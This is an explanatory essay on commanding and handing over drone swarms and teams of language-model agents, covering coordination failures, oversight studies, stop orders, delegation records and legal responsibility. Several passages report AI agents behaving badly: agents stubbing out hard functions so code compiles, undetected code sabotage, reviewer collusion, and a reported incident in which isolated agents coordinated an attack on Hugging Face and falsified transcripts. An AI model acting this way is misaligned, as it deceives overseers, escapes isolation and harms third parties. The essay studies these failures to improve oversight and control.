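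The commander could check by sending drone 7 to photograph the same sheep. If drone 7 also labels the sheep as a person, drone 6's camera is probably not the cause. A second drone mistaking sheep for people elsewhere would also be strong evidence of a fault in the software the drones share. If each drone independently had a 1% chance of a camera fault that morning, the chance that at least one of the other eleven had one would be only about 10%.

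### Correcting a swarm too soon

A commander can also weaken their control of a subgroup by giving it too much attention. Some swarms perform better for a while if the commander leaves them alone, which researchers call neglect benevolence. In the fan-out formula, by contrast, an agent's performance falls while the commander ignores it.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people each guided 40 simulated ground robots around a 100 by 100 metre square containing 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm was of little use.

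Participants could stop the robots, give them a direction or make them keep a suitable distance from each other. Every robot had an error in its sense of direction, so an order to go east sent them in different directions. Every two seconds, each robot changed its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours'. For instance, if three neighbouring robots started at 60, 100 and 110 degrees, they would settle on 90, which is due east. Each new order introduced new errors, and the averaging had to start again.

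Each participant worked with no delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Orders given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity measures how well the swarm holds together and falls to zero if the swarm breaks into separate pieces. With a delay, people gave fewer orders and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence, because the robots had more time to settle between orders.

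That is reasonable evidence that waiting improves cohesion, but not that it improves the mission. With the delay, the swarm was better connected, but people found significantly fewer targets. The prediction raised that number to a level not significantly different from the one with no delay. The delay changed both how long people waited and how much they knew, so a clearer test would make some participants wait between orders while still showing them the robots' current positions.

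Waiting also helped more with some kinds of orders than others. Participants who often told the robots to adjust their spacing covered more ground, but their swarms strayed further from the chosen direction. Participants who did so less often gave more orders that ended with the robots agreeing on a direction. The number of targets found did not differ between these approaches.

The mathematical case for waiting is stronger. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and gave a method for calculating the best time to send the next order. A later experiment, *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), found that people could learn to choose a time close to the best one. Displays that made the robots' progress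 towards agreement easier to see could improve people's timing.

A commander's display could therefore show whether a group is still settling after an order, so the commander knows when to wait before giving another. This would help only with agents that adjust to each other, not with drones that each follow their own route. If a swarm is heading for a helicopter, the commander should give a new order without waiting for the swarm to settle.

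### When one drone's mistake spreads

Agents that copy their neighbours can also copy their neighbours' mistakes. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* reports an example involving Russia's V2U attack drones. Each drone has wings of a different colour, and the colours set the order in which the drones take targets. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may take a target out of turn, and its followers may then do the same.

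Suppose the river group worked this way, with drones 1 to 4 assigned to a bridge, a weir, a campsite and a car park in that order. Drone 2 loses sight of drone 1 behind some trees and moves up to the bridge. Drone 3 responds by moving to the weir, and drone 4 then moves to the campsite. One blocked view has changed three of the four assignments, leaving two drones at the bridge and none at the car park.

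The evidence that V2Us do this is weak. The Straits Times gives no source for it and describes no particular case. Other reports support parts of the account. In Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, an observer named Serhii describes seven drones circling above a village before they dived, and says one had wing markings that help the drones recognise each other. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* also mentions visual markings, and cites Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us that found none of the radio parts an operator would need to control them. If that is right, an operator could not correct a mistake after launch.

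Much of this information comes from the Ukrainian side of the war. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) says only that the drone may have a swarm capability. The markings are therefore fairly plausible, but the spreading mistake is best treated as an illustration of what could go wrong.

A drone could avoid this mistake by keeping its own task when it loses sight of the drone ahead. The risk, as in a split team, is that no drone will visit the bridge if drone 1 really has crashed.

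Averaging between neighbours is safer against random errors but can still spread a persistent one. Suppose four robots should all head straight ahead, but one has a stuck compass and always heads 60 degrees to the right. If the other three repeatedly average all four headings, they will be heading 15 degrees to the right after one round, 26 after two and 35 after three. Walker and colleagues' simulation runs one round every two seconds. At that rate, the three robots are within four degrees of the faulty robot's heading after 20 seconds. The group then looks well coordinated on the commander's screen, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

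The robots could ignore the highest and lowest headings before taking the average. In this example, the three sound robots would then stay on course. But they would also ignore a single robot that had turned away from a power line the others hadn't detected, so obstacle warnings need a separate message.

### Relay aircraft, boundaries and recall

A relay aircraft above the ridge would carry the valley group's messages when the direct path is blocked. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ впервые управлял боевыми дронами в системе роя* describes a test of this in Oklahoma by the American company Shield AI. One of its V-BAT aircraft connected a ground station with fast attack drones called Hornets and passed on new tasks when jamming blocked the direct signal. The report is based on another news site's account of the company's announcement and gives no failure rate, so it offers evidence that a relay can work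 but doesn't show how reliably.

A relay also adds a single point of failure. If it breaks down, all four valley drones may lose contact and start their lost-link behaviour at the same moment. Like the drone at the embankment, the relay has to stay in place all the time, which ties up two of the twelve drones even if the ridge is only four minutes from the base.

A geographic boundary limits where a group can go, even when nobody can reach it by radio. The commander could keep the valley drones out of a helicopter's landing area by loading the boundary before take-off. The boundary needs a margin because reported positions are never exact. Adams and colleagues treated the OFFSET vehicles' positions as approximate because of GPS error. If a drone's position may be wrong by 10 metres and it needs another 10 metres to stop, its boundary should lie at least 20 metres outside the landing area.

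A boundary can also conflict with other safety rules. Suppose the commander draws one along the ridge to keep the valley group in the valley, and the radio then fails. The lost-link routine sends the drones back to the western base, but the boundary stops them at the ridge, where they hover until their batteries run out. The software should test every return route against every boundary before take-off, and allow drones to cross some boundaries on their way home.

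Group recall brings a whole subgroup home with one order, so the commander can end a spreading mistake quickly without working out which drone started it. In OFFSET, the commander could select a running task from a list and end it, instead of dealing with each vehicle separately. But a group that has lost its link can't receive a recall, so it will return only if its drones already have instructions to do so.

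A recall also makes it easy to act on a wrong diagnosis. If the commander recalls all four valley drones because of one dirty lens, the valley goes unsearched. When they land together, one person who takes five minutes to change each battery needs 20 minutes to get all four ready. Reversing a recall of all twelve drones would take an hour.

If a fault isn't immediately dangerous, the commander could tell the group to hold before recalling it. The valley drones in the earlier example can hover for six minutes, long enough to compare their pictures and send home only the drone with the dirty lens.

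## Does the same problem arise with teams of software agents?

Yes, a person who directs several software agents also has limited attention, has to make sure every new agent gets a briefing, and can lose track of a subgroup. In some ways the problem is worse, because anyone can copy a software agent in seconds, agents can start more agents by themselves, and each one writes faster than a person can read.

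Most new software agents run on a language model, a program that generates text. The agent gets the next step from the model, carries it out with tools such as a file editor or a web browser, and sends the result back to the model. It repeats this until the job is finished.

### How one agent delegates to others

Suppose that after the flood the rescue service has 900 reports from residents and wants one list of people who are still missing. The commander gives the job to a coordinating agent, which works in six steps:

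1. Split: it divides the reports into three batches of 300.
2. Start: it starts three batch agents, each a fresh run of the same language model.
3. Instruct: it tells each one which reports to read and how to write down the results.
4. Permit: it lets each one read its own batch and write to one file, but not contact anybody.
5. Collect: it waits for the three files and asks for corrections if something is missing.
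6. Merge: it combines the files into one list and removes duplicates.

The instructions are the batch agent's whole briefing. If the coordinator knows that 40 people from one street are safe in a sports hall but leaves this out, the batch agents will list those people as missing. Merging also takes some judgement, because Jon Smith in the first batch and John Smyth in the third may be the same person, and neither batch agent saw the other's reports.

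The coordinator is a leader because it can give the batch agents orders. The commander may deal only with the coordinator and never learn how many other agents there are.

### Tasks, subgroups, custody and budgets

The terms used for drones mostly carry over.

| | Drone team | Missing-persons team |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Search a farm | Read reports 1 to 300 |
| Subgroup | The valley group | The agents that one coordinator started |
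| Custody | Permission to give orders and a working radio link | Permission to give orders and access to the running agent |
| Energy | Battery charge | A limit on text, money or computing time |

Custody can break down in the same way. The commander has the right to stop a batch agent but can't do so if only the coordinator knows it exists.

Developers often measure a computing budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Suppose a batch agent has 700,000 tokens to process 300 reports, at 2,000 tokens each, and write a final file, which uses 40,000. This work takes 640,000 tokens and leaves a reserve of 60,000. If one report is unreadable and the agent keeps retrying it, 30 attempts at 2,000 tokens each use up the reserve. The agent may then stop before it has written the file.

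*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from systems in real use, in which agents overran their token limits, got stuck in loops, exhausted their budgets or retried endlessly.

A drone's battery ends its flight within about half an hour, even if nobody is watching, but a software agent without a budget can run for days. The commander can also raise a budget at any time, so it works as a safety limit only if the agents can't raise it themselves.

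### Copies, descendants and speed

The comparison with drones begins to fail as the number of agents grows. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software agents are easy to duplicate, so a company can spread the cost of developing one system over millions of copies.

Control of an agent is harder to transfer if the agent has been copied. Suppose somebody copies an agent that has the password to the rescue service's text-message system. If the commander hands the original to a second leader, the copy still has the password and still answers to the commander, so the second leader doesn't control everything that can send messages. To cut off the copy, the leaders would have to cancel the password and issue a new one to the original.

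When agents can start other agents, the team can also grow without the commander deciding that it should. If the coordinator starts three agents, each agent starts three helpers and each helper starts three more, the team has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 members, of which the commander started only one.

Speed is the other big difference. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, cite measurements of coding agents that produced 33.9 to 46.8 tokens per second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. An agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as a person reads. A commander who read everything would have a fan-out of less than one, so anyone supervising a team of these agents has to leave most of their output unread.

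Software agents are easier to manage than aircraft in some respects. A commander can pause one halfway through a task without having to keep it in the air, and can restore a deleted file from a backup.

### One engineer and 64 agents

The best-documented success is the translation of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The engineer Jarred Sumner chose Rust because it prevents many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the roughly 50 workflows he used over 11 days in May 2026. Each workflow was a loop in which some agents wrote code, others reviewed it and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once.

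Sumner and an agent spent about three hours discussing how to translate typical pieces of code, and the agent turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before using it on all 1,448.

The first full run went wrong after about two minutes because the agents shared one working copy of the code. One agent temporarily removed its unfinished changes, another put them back, and a further command discarded unfinished changes. Sumner wanted to give every agent its own copy, but the disk was too small. He instead divided the agents among four copies, with 16 on each, and had the workflow forbid the commands that had caused the trouble. This is another form of the one-leader rule, since two agents must not change the same files without knowing about each other.

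Later, when Sumner asked for code that would compile into a working program, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He changed the reviewing agents' instructions, and the problem stopped within hours. He generally corrected the workflow instead of individual mistakes, much as a drone commander changes an order to a whole subgroup.

Agents wrote up to 1,300 lines of code per minute. Long and colleagues cite a reading speed of 20 to 40 lines per minute, so keeping up at that rate would have taken 33 to 65 people. The checks therefore had to come from several sources.

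| Checked by | What they checked |
|---|---|
| The Rust compiler | Whether the code followed the rules of the language. At one stage it listed about 16,000 errors |
| Bun's existing tests | Whether the new version behaved like the old one. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million separate checks |
| Reviewing agents | Whether each change contained a mistake. Two agents reviewed each change without seeing the writer's reasoning |
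| Sumner | The written guide, the workflows' output, whether the tests were really running, and much of the code |

Sumner accepted the new version after it had passed every test on all six types of computer that Bun supports and he had tried a number of commands by hand. The change added just over a million lines, so he could not have read all of it in 11 days. Reading it at 40 lines per minute would take 420 hours, and 11 days have only 264.

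The new version introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has fixed. In one, a line of code ran in developers' test builds but was missing from the builds that users install. Most of the faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently, which reviewers can easily miss. The reviewing agents also ran on the same kind of model as the agents that wrote the code, so both may have overlooked some of the same mistakes.

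Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and develops Claude, the model he used, so his account is not independent. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, found a then-unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Anthropic's Claude Code. This supports the claim that the company had put the new version to use, but it doesn't measure the version's quality. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers about a year. The agents' work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices.

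The success is evidence that one person can direct dozens of agents, but the job suited agents unusually well. The old version showed exactly what the new one should do, and more than a million automatic checks could compare the two. A team compiling a list of missing people has no such checks, because nobody knows the correct list beforehand.

The Bun team also changed constantly without needing handovers. Agents finished, new ones started from the same written guide, and Sumner stayed in charge throughout. When agents are interchangeable and their knowledge is in a file, starting a new one is often simpler than passing an existing one to another leader.

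### People who supervise several coding agents

Most developers work with far fewer agents than Sumner did. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers in their own research organisation. Eight usually ran three coding sessions at once. None had directly run more than eight sessions, though one could also send small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. The developers didn't notice when agents had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what. Operators of simulated aircraft also failed to notice problems, and these caused their longest delays.

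The researchers then built a tool with a planning screen, a log and a display of which agents needed attention. Sixteen developers did matched tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed 63% more work in the same time and supervised one more agent at the peak, on average. They also said keeping track took less effort.

The tool did not significantly improve the developers' sense of control or how well they thought they could redirect an agent. With 16 people and short tasks, the study could have missed a modest improvement. Even so, it is a warning that a display can help people keep more agents busy without helping them judge the results.

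Judging the results is difficult even with one agent. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged the work. When a monitor gave explicit warnings, 56% still accepted the harmful code. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing hidden defects. They had run general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

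A general check of the missing-persons list would be to confirm that the file opens and has about the right number of names. A better one would be to add ten invented reports, three of them about the same person, and see whether eight new names appear. Somebody would then have to remove the invented names.

The amount of human checking needed also depends on factors other than the agents' accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but only 29.6% of the second's. For 900 reports, that would be about 353 and 266 reports. The second system may have given better signals about which answers were doubtful, so reviewers spent less time on correct ones.

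Many organisations supervise their agents closely. In a survey of 86 systems in real use, also cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74% relied mainly on people to judge the results. In Bun, by contrast, agents worked for days.

Evidence on supervision is still limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, or on theory without data. The experiments therefore show what people overlook better than they show how many agents one person can safely supervise.

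### How teams of software agents fail

A team can also fail while every agent appears to be working normally. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines seven software frameworks for building agent teams and identifies 14 kinds of failure in three categories. Six expert annotators helped analyse more than 200 tasks, and the full dataset contains 1,642 traces (written records of what the agents did). *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* gives the share of each category in an analysis of just over 200 traces.

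| Category | Share of failures | What it could look like in the missing-persons team |
|---|---|---|
| Poor specification or design | 42% | Nobody tells the agents whether someone staying with friends counts as missing |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | One agent finds that two names belong to the same person but doesn't pass this on |
| Poor checking of the result | 21% | The coordinator accepts a list that leaves out 50 reports |

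These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often a team fails. The agents also ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have overtaken. Better models may make fewer mistakes in reading and reasoning, but they can still receive vague orders, so the largest category may not shrink as fast as the others.

Cemri and colleagues also note that agent teams often did little better than a single agent on common tests. Before splitting a job, the commander may want to consider whether one agent could do it, since a single agent's work needs no merging and leaves only one record to check.

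Newer case studies show how agents can make each other's judgements worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that estimated probabilities. In one group, the agents criticised each other's answers, and the pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. A third group settled near the midpoint of its members' estimates. The robots that averaged their headings with a faulty neighbour went wrong in a similar way, because there too agreement looked like a sign of success.

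These are individual cases, so they don't show how common such mistakes are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies many more conversations between agents, but only ones that ended in a wrong answer. Its classification can help developers recognise a failing discussion but doesn't show how often discussion helps. Another limitation is that language models did part of the classification.

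Hammond and colleagues group the risks by the agents' goals and by what people want from the agents. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal interfere with each other, as the Bun agents did in their shared files. Conflict occurs when agents have different goals, such as when the rescue service's agent and a hospital's agent both try to book the last ambulance. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as when a reviewing agent approves bad code to help the agent that wrote it.

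In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, about a week after the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An OpenAI team had seen early signs of such behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related problem in early July did not know how serious it was.

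### Identities, records, permissions and stop orders

Many proposed remedies resemble those for drones, but they have to cover agents that the commander has never dealt with. A good first step is to give every agent its own identity, issued by the system that starts it. A copy gets a new identity and no passwords until somebody grants them. The commander can then cancel one agent's access without affecting the others. In the Shadow crash, a second aircraft obeyed an engine-stop order left over from the first. The crash is evidence that orders need to be addressed to a specific recipient, though it doesn't prove that identities would work as well for software.

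The system can then record who delegated what to whom. For the missing-persons team, three lines of the record might look like this:

| Agent | Started by | May do | Budget in tokens | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Commander | Read all 900 reports, write the list | 2,500,000 | 18:00 |
| A1 | A | Read reports 1 to 300, write one file | 700,000 | 16:00 |
| A1a | A1 | Read reports 1 to 50, report to A1 | 120,000 | 15:00 |

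If the list contains a strange name from report 32, the commander can trace it to A1a and check that agent's other 49 reports first. The agents must not be able to edit the record, because a record they can alter is weak evidence of what they did. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined from the July incident contained passages that agents had falsified, all on a small scale.

The table also shows permissions shrinking at each delegation. An agent can pass on only what it has, so A1 can't let A1a read report 400 or send a text message. A1a's budget of 120,000 tokens likewise comes out of A1's 700,000. OpenAI describes an agent that had doubts about running unauthorised code but went ahead after another agent announced that it had permission. With shrinking permissions, that announcement would have made no difference if the system enforced the limits.

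Written instructions alone don't enforce anything. Telling the Bun agents to avoid certain commands stopped them from undoing each other's work. But some tests used so much memory and processing power that Sumner decided he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'". He set limits in the operating system, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

Even when permissions shrink, agents can combine them to do things that none could do alone. Suppose one agent may read residents' phone numbers and another may send text messages to any number it receives. Together they can text all the residents. The commander therefore has to consider what the whole team could do, as well as what each agent could do separately.

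A stop order has to reach every agent below the coordinator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recursive shutdown, in which a coordinator that receives a stop order passes it on to the agents it started. In the team of 40, the order would travel down three levels. But if one of the coordinator's three agents has crashed, the 12 agents below it never receive the order, so they keep running.

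*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends two more controls. Each agent has a limited lifespan, so an abandoned one shuts down by itself, much as a leader's authority over a drone expires. The platform also limits how many agents can run at once and how many resources they can use. A limit of 20 agents would have kept the example team from reaching 40. These recommendations are based on reasoning about how systems fail, not on a measured reduction in failures.

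The system can also stop the team by using the delegation record to contact all 40 agents directly. It should block new agents before it stops the existing ones. Otherwise an agent near the bottom could start three more while the order is on its way.

The order also has to come soon enough. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is a false alarm. In that time, one agent writing 33.9 tokens per second can produce about 46,000 words. In the long term, OpenAI aims to have software shut down severe cases automatically, which would be faster but would interrupt useful work whenever the alarm is false.

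A stop order can't reverse some actions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for software agents, and that damage from irreversible actions may be impossible to undo. The rescue service can correct a wrong name in a file, but it can't take back a message telling a family that someone is missing. The commander should therefore keep the permission to send such messages and let the agents only draft them.

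## Who is responsible for an agent that has changed hands?

US rules hold particular people responsible for an agent, but they don't specify exactly when that responsibility passes to a new leader. The experts in Wolter and Davikoff's study raised this question but could not agree on an answer. According to Unmanned Airspace's *How many drones/pilotless eVTOLs can a single operator manage?*, NASA's working group on multi-aircraft operations now has one subgroup studying crew roles and handovers and another looking for gaps in the regulations.

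A rule about when responsibility transfers can determine who had the duty to keep a drone safe at the time it caused harm, but not whose mistake caused the harm, because that mistake may have been made much earlier.

### When could responsibility pass?

Suppose the commander hands drone 10 to the second leader in the flood search:

- 14:10:00: the commander offers the drone.
- 14:10:20: the second leader accepts it.
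- 14:10:24: the drone stops obeying the commander and starts obeying the second leader.
- 14:10:30: the second leader switches on its light, which confirms that the new leader has control.
- 14:10:50: the second leader gives the first order that changes its flight.

At some point the drone hits a power line and falls on a resident. The table shows who would be responsible under each of four possible rules. The last row shows which leader the drone was actually obeying.

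| Responsibility passes at | Crash at 14:10:10 | Crash at 14:10:22 | Crash at 14:10:27 | Crash at 14:10:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | Second leader | Second leader | Second leader | Second leader |
| Acceptance | Commander | Second leader | Second leader | Second leader |
| Confirmed control | Commander | Commander | Commander | Second leader |
| First order | Commander | Commander | Commander | Commander |
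| *Leader the drone obeys* | *Commander* | *Commander* | *Second leader* | *Second leader* |

The offer is the worst point at which to transfer responsibility, because a commander could get rid of a failing drone by sending a message that nobody has read. Waiting for the second leader's first order would transfer it too late. A drone that is searching well may need no orders for two minutes, so it could fly more than a kilometre under the second leader while the commander remained responsible.

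If responsibility passes when the second leader accepts the drone, the handover is easy to prove and the second leader can refuse it. But the drone still obeys the commander for four seconds after the second leader becomes responsible for it, and this delay could last several minutes if the transfer fails.

Confirmed control errs the other way, since the commander is responsible for six seconds without being able to give orders, but it is still the better default. The commander knows a transfer is under way, chose when to start it and could have waited until the drone was clear of the power line. The second leader can't be sure of having control until the light comes on. The moment of the switch matches the drone's behaviour exactly, but neither leader knows about it until the confirmation arrives, so it is more useful to investigators than to the leaders.

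The rule needs an exception for a lost confirmation. Otherwise the commander could stay responsible for the rest of the flight while someone else controls the drone. Each leader should answer for the orders they give, and the commander should still have to warn nearby aircraft and find out who has the drone.

Timing alone also isn't enough to assign blame fairly. Suppose the commander sets the drone's minimum height too low at 14:09, and the drone hits the power line at 14:10:40. By then the second leader has had confirmed control for ten seconds, or 100 metres of flight. The second leader has the duty to act, but most of the blame belongs to the commander. Investigators already divide blame this way, as the NTSB did after the Nogales crash.

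### Civil rules in the United States

Under the FAA's Part 107, which has governed small commercial drones since 2016, every flight has a remote pilot in command who is directly responsible for the operation and has the final say over it. An operator may designate this pilot before or during the flight, so the role can change in the air, but Part 107 doesn't specify exactly when it changes. The rule also requires the pilot in command to be able to direct the drone. This is a reason not to transfer responsibility when a handover is first offered, because the receiving pilot can't yet direct the drone.

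The pilot must also make sure that the drone won't unduly endanger anyone if it goes out of control for any reason. The commander is therefore still responsible when drone 9 flies behind the ridge. Investigators would ask whether its lost-link behaviour was safe for that valley. If the second leader may take over drone 9 once the commander's authority expires, the two bases should agree in writing that the second leader then also becomes the pilot in command.

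Part 107 normally bars one person from being pilot in command of several drones at once, but the FAA can waive this. Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues* describes recent approvals for one pilot to oversee up to four of the company's drones. (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight".) The Las Vegas police received approval in September 2025 and the New York Power Authority in January 2026. The FAA then created a simpler process for public safety organisations and approved 12 more agencies, including the police in New York and San Francisco. The drones typically fly no higher than 200 feet or stay within 50 feet of a structure, where crewed aircraft are rare.

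Skydio credits its software with keeping the pilot's workload manageable. The article is sponsored content from a company that sells the drones, and it gives no figures for workload, errors or accidents. The approvals are evidence that the FAA accepts the arrangement under certain conditions, but they don't show how well it works.

With a limit of four drones per pilot, the twelve drones in the flood search would need three pilots, perhaps one for each subgroup. Moving drone 5 from the town group to the river group would then change its pilot in command, even if both pilots sat in the same room. If the river pilot already had four drones in the air, that pilot could not accept drone 5.

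A pilot also needs room for one more drone when relieving one whose battery is low. Skydio describes the pilot sending a second drone to take over, which leaves the same pilot responsible for both. A pilot with four drones in the air can't launch a replacement until one has landed, so a pilot who wants to relieve drones without leaving gaps in coverage can keep only three on watch.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would allow routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight without a separate waiver for each case, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* explains that Part 107 makes the pilot responsible for compliance, while the proposal would make organisations responsible for safety management, maintenance and oversight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) adds that operators would have to train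 their staff, make sure they were fit for duty and keep detailed records.

Under such a rule, a handover between two pilots in the same rescue service would not change which organisation answers to the FAA, so the exact second of the handover would matter less, at least to the regulator. If the eastern base belonged to a different service, the responsible organisation could change in mid-flight, and the two services would still have to agree on when.

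None of this is in force yet. The FAA missed a 2 April 2026 deadline for the final rule. On 10 July, it sent the rule to the White House office that reviews federal regulations, without making the contents public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The office was still reviewing it in early December, shortly before another deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final version may differ from the proposal, and the FAA's own *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) still lists issuing it as a step to take.

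### Military rules

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It excludes unarmed vehicles, so it wouldn't cover the flood drones even if the army flew them. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

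Several people can therefore owe this care at the same time. An officer who authorised a mission remains answerable for that decision after another operator takes over the weapon. But the directive has no rule for when one commander's responsibility ends and another's begins.

That omission matters because a weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. Suppose one commander authorises an attack on a radar station at any time before 15:00, and a second commander takes over the weapon at 14:40, knowing that friendly troops will reach the station at 14:50. The directive doesn't specify which commander's intentions count. The safest arrangement would be to suspend every inherited target until the new commander confirms it.

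The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* had an explicit rule for lost links. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost communications, it could not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version drops that rule, but its definitions keep much of the restriction. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon designed to choose new targets when the link breaks counts as autonomous, and most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

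A weapon that can't finish an attack as intended must also either stop or request input from its operator. If it has no link to the operator, it must stop.

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, called the directive an inadequate response to accountability and other concerns. The criticism is fair for handovers, because an armed force could follow every clause and still have two officers who each believe the other is in charge.

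In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews, to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged the department to tighten its definitions. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a properly designated succession of individuals. That would rule out an improvised handover to someone without authority, but it doesn't specify when a proper handover takes effect.

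International law adds command responsibility. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under his or her effective control if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States has not joined the treaty, but it recognises a similar principle.

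Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, so being named as commander on a chart isn't enough. In 2003, appeals judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided, by three votes to two, that prosecutors could not charge a commander over crimes his subordinates had committed before he took command. The narrow vote shows that responsibility after a change of command is contested even when the subordinates are human.

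Command responsibility fits drones poorly because it requires a subordinate to commit a crime, which a drone can't do. The doctrine could apply to a commander whose operators deliberately misuse armed drones. If a drone cut off by jamming hits the wrong building by itself, a court would have to look at the commander's own decisions, such as sending it there without a safe response to a lost link.

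In 2019, states meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under these principles, accountability cannot pass to machines, and weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. The principles don't help to decide which of two commanders is responsible for an agent transferred between them. In 2023, the states asked an expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. As of March 2026, international forums still had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

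### Does autonomy leave nobody to blame?

Some philosophers think that a clear rule about handovers would not be enough, because nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. Suppose the allocation software moves drone 10 from a farm to a barn at 14:20 without asking anyone. The commander hands the drone to the second leader at 14:22. A minute later, the drone's image software, which learned from example photographs, fails to recognise a thin cable, and the drone hits it and falls on a resident.

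The commander didn't choose the barn and was no longer in charge of the drone. The second leader, who had taken it over, hadn't chosen its task or its software. The developers could not have predicted this particular failure.

Andreas Matthias (2004) called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap". He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can know enough about its behaviour and control it. Because the makers and operators of a machine that learns can't fully predict what it will do, he concluded that they can't always be held responsible for the results.

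In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to weapons that make their own choices. He considered blaming the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself. The programmers may have warned users about the weapon's limits, neither they nor the officer determines its later choices, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow believed that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. A handover adds the second leader to his list, but it also gives both leaders another excuse.

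The main disagreement is over whether a person must foresee the exact accident to be responsible for it, or only that kind of accident. Nobody foresaw exactly how drone 10 would crash, but anyone who knows the valley could have foreseen that a low-flying drone might hit a cable. Similarly, we hold dog owners responsible because they can foresee that a dog might bite, even though they can't predict when.

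Sparrow anticipated part of this reply. He accepted that officers take responsibility for artillery shells that miss, but thought it less fair to blame officers as weapons become more autonomous. His argument is plausible for a machine that chooses whom to attack, but much less convincing for drone 10, which flew to a barn within limits that people had set.

The law could also make the rescue service pay for the injury without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. This would help the resident and encourage the service to buy safer drones. It would not answer Sparrow's objection, which is about blame rather than compensation.

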